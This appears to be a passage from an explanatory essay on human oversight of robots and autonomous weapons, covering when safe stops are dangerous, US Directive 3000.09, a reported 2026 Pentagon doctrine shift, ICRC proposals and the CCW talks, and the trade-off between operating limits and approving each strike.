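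Limiting a robot also prevents it from doing work it could have done safely outside the limit. Formosa and Ryan stress this loss when they object to confining robots as a substitute for moral reasoning. Zhu and Cai suggest starting narrow and widening what a system may do only where there is evidence that it can detect failures, recover from them safely and stay under human control. They point out that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than a seemingly harmless program with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

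### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stop works well for the tea robot because little happens while it stands in the living room. Stopping can be dangerous for other machines. A robot lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair can't stop halfway, a drone that stops flying falls, and a car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train.

Suppose a self-driving car stops in a motorway lane to ask about an object ahead and waits 56 seconds for an answer, the average with 8 operators. If the lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 16 will come up behind it in that time. If the chance of the stop causing a serious crash is one in 10,000 and such a crash would cost £1 million, the delay costs £100 on average.

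If the car would be wrong about the object 2% of the time and the operator 1% of the time, and a mistake would do £5,000 of damage, asking the operator avoids £50 of expected harm. Under the rule for asking, that doesn't justify stopping in the lane, but it easily justifies waiting on the hard shoulder, where the delay might cost 50 pence.

A robot often has to do something before it can stop safely. The car has to reach the shoulder and the lifting robot has to lower the patient, and both must do this without help, because they stop when no human has answered. A drone needs enough battery left to land. Engineers who rely on safe stops therefore cannot leave out the difficult autonomous skills, and they have to choose in advance what counts as a safe place.

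It also helps if the robot asks earlier. Before driving onto the rails, a car could ask whether it can clear the level crossing, and a lifting robot could ask for confirmation while the patient is still on the bed. But the robot must then predict where it will need help, and it will ask many questions that turn out to be unnecessary.

### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

Weapons make the choice between these arrangements much harder, because people may die whether the machine fires, waits or stops. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this phrase has not changed since the directive's first version in 2012 and has been central to the US position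 at the United Nations.

The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, so the operator is in the loop, in the terms used for household robots. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it, but the operator can override it and is therefore on the loop. The directive also allows weapons that nobody supervises.

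Its main safeguards come before the weapon is used:

- Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must do so again before anyone fields them.
- The military must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat them.
- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.
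- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the weapon does.

The third combines limits with a safe stop. Some weapons do not need the senior approvals, including operator-supervised systems that fire at objects such as missiles to protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks.

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgment but thought the new directive had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean a decision about each target, or one decision to send out a hundred drones.

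Pentagon thinking has since moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The new text envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI doing so "with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A longer version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, mentions a presidential memorandum from June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the 2023 terms may not last.

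### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. It has been commenting on a draft from UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The draft already requires human judgment and control, and prohibits using an autonomous weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for two additions, both about targets.

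The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including those triggered by a person's presence or approach. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them.

The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other objects are military targets only temporarily. A civilian bus becomes one when it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its normal route, which could happen after a commander activates a weapon but before it strikes. An earlier draft contained this restriction, but negotiators removed it.

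Since 2021, the ICRC has held that states should limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes, so that people can exercise judgment about a specific attack. It also holds that states should keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present.

Limits on area and duration reinforce each other, as some invented figures show. Suppose that vehicles the software could mistake for tanks enter a region at a rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour would meet 0.01 of them on average, or one in every hundred missions. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for two days would meet an average of 9.6. A commander can also check the smaller area just before the attack, but any picture of the larger one will be out of date by the second day.

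### Where the UN talks stand

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The CCW's members then met in Geneva to decide what to do with it, and agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing an international instrument, without committing to make it binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

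The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The Associated Press explains in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution approved by a UN General Assembly committee in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

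### Limits on use in place of approval for each strike

The best reason to accept limits instead of approvals is speed. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres per second, will arrive in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each interception, she needs 100 seconds, and some will get through. She could approve all ten at once, but that would be a type decision to fire at whatever the radar identifies as a missile during the next minute or so. The directive's exemption for defending ships and bases allows roughly this.

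Enemies jam radio links, and a weapon that needs remote approval for each strike is useless without its link. This gives armies a reason to build weapons that can strike without one. A commander who spends an hour setting careful limits on such a weapon's area, time and type of target may also give the strikes more thought than an operator who approves forty in that hour after a glance at each.

But a commander who sets limits has to decide before the weapon meets its target, and a soldier may have surrendered by the time it does. A human who approves the strike can see this and refuse, while a weapon working within its limits will attack unless its software recognises surrender. Formosa and Ryan report another problem from Heather Roff and David Danks. An ordinary bomb is easy to predict, but one with built-in ethical constraints may hold back if it detects a child. Most people would want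 that, but the more such judgments a weapon makes, the harder it is for a commander to know what she is ordering.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes. Robert Sparrow argues that sending a machine to kill people shows disrespect for the humanity of one's enemies. Tight limits on where and how long the machine operates don't answer this objection, though a ban on targeting people largely would.

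The argument from speed is also often weaker for attack than for defense. It is convincing for incoming missiles because the defenders did not choose the timing. An army that sends drones to look for tanks chooses when to attack, and it can often wait for someone to check the picture. If it doesn't wait because the enemy's drones don't wait either, both sides might be better off under a treaty that slowed them both down. But neither has much reason to slow down alone, which helps explain why such a treaty is so hard to get.

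Limits are therefore a reasonable replacement for human approval when a weapon defends a ship against missiles, which have nobody on board and no civilian use, but a poor one when the targets are people. Tanks fall somewhere between, even under the ICRC's proposals. If a tank's crew climbs out to surrender, the tank is still a military objective by nature, but the crew are no longer lawful targets. An operator who saw them could hold fire until they had moved away.
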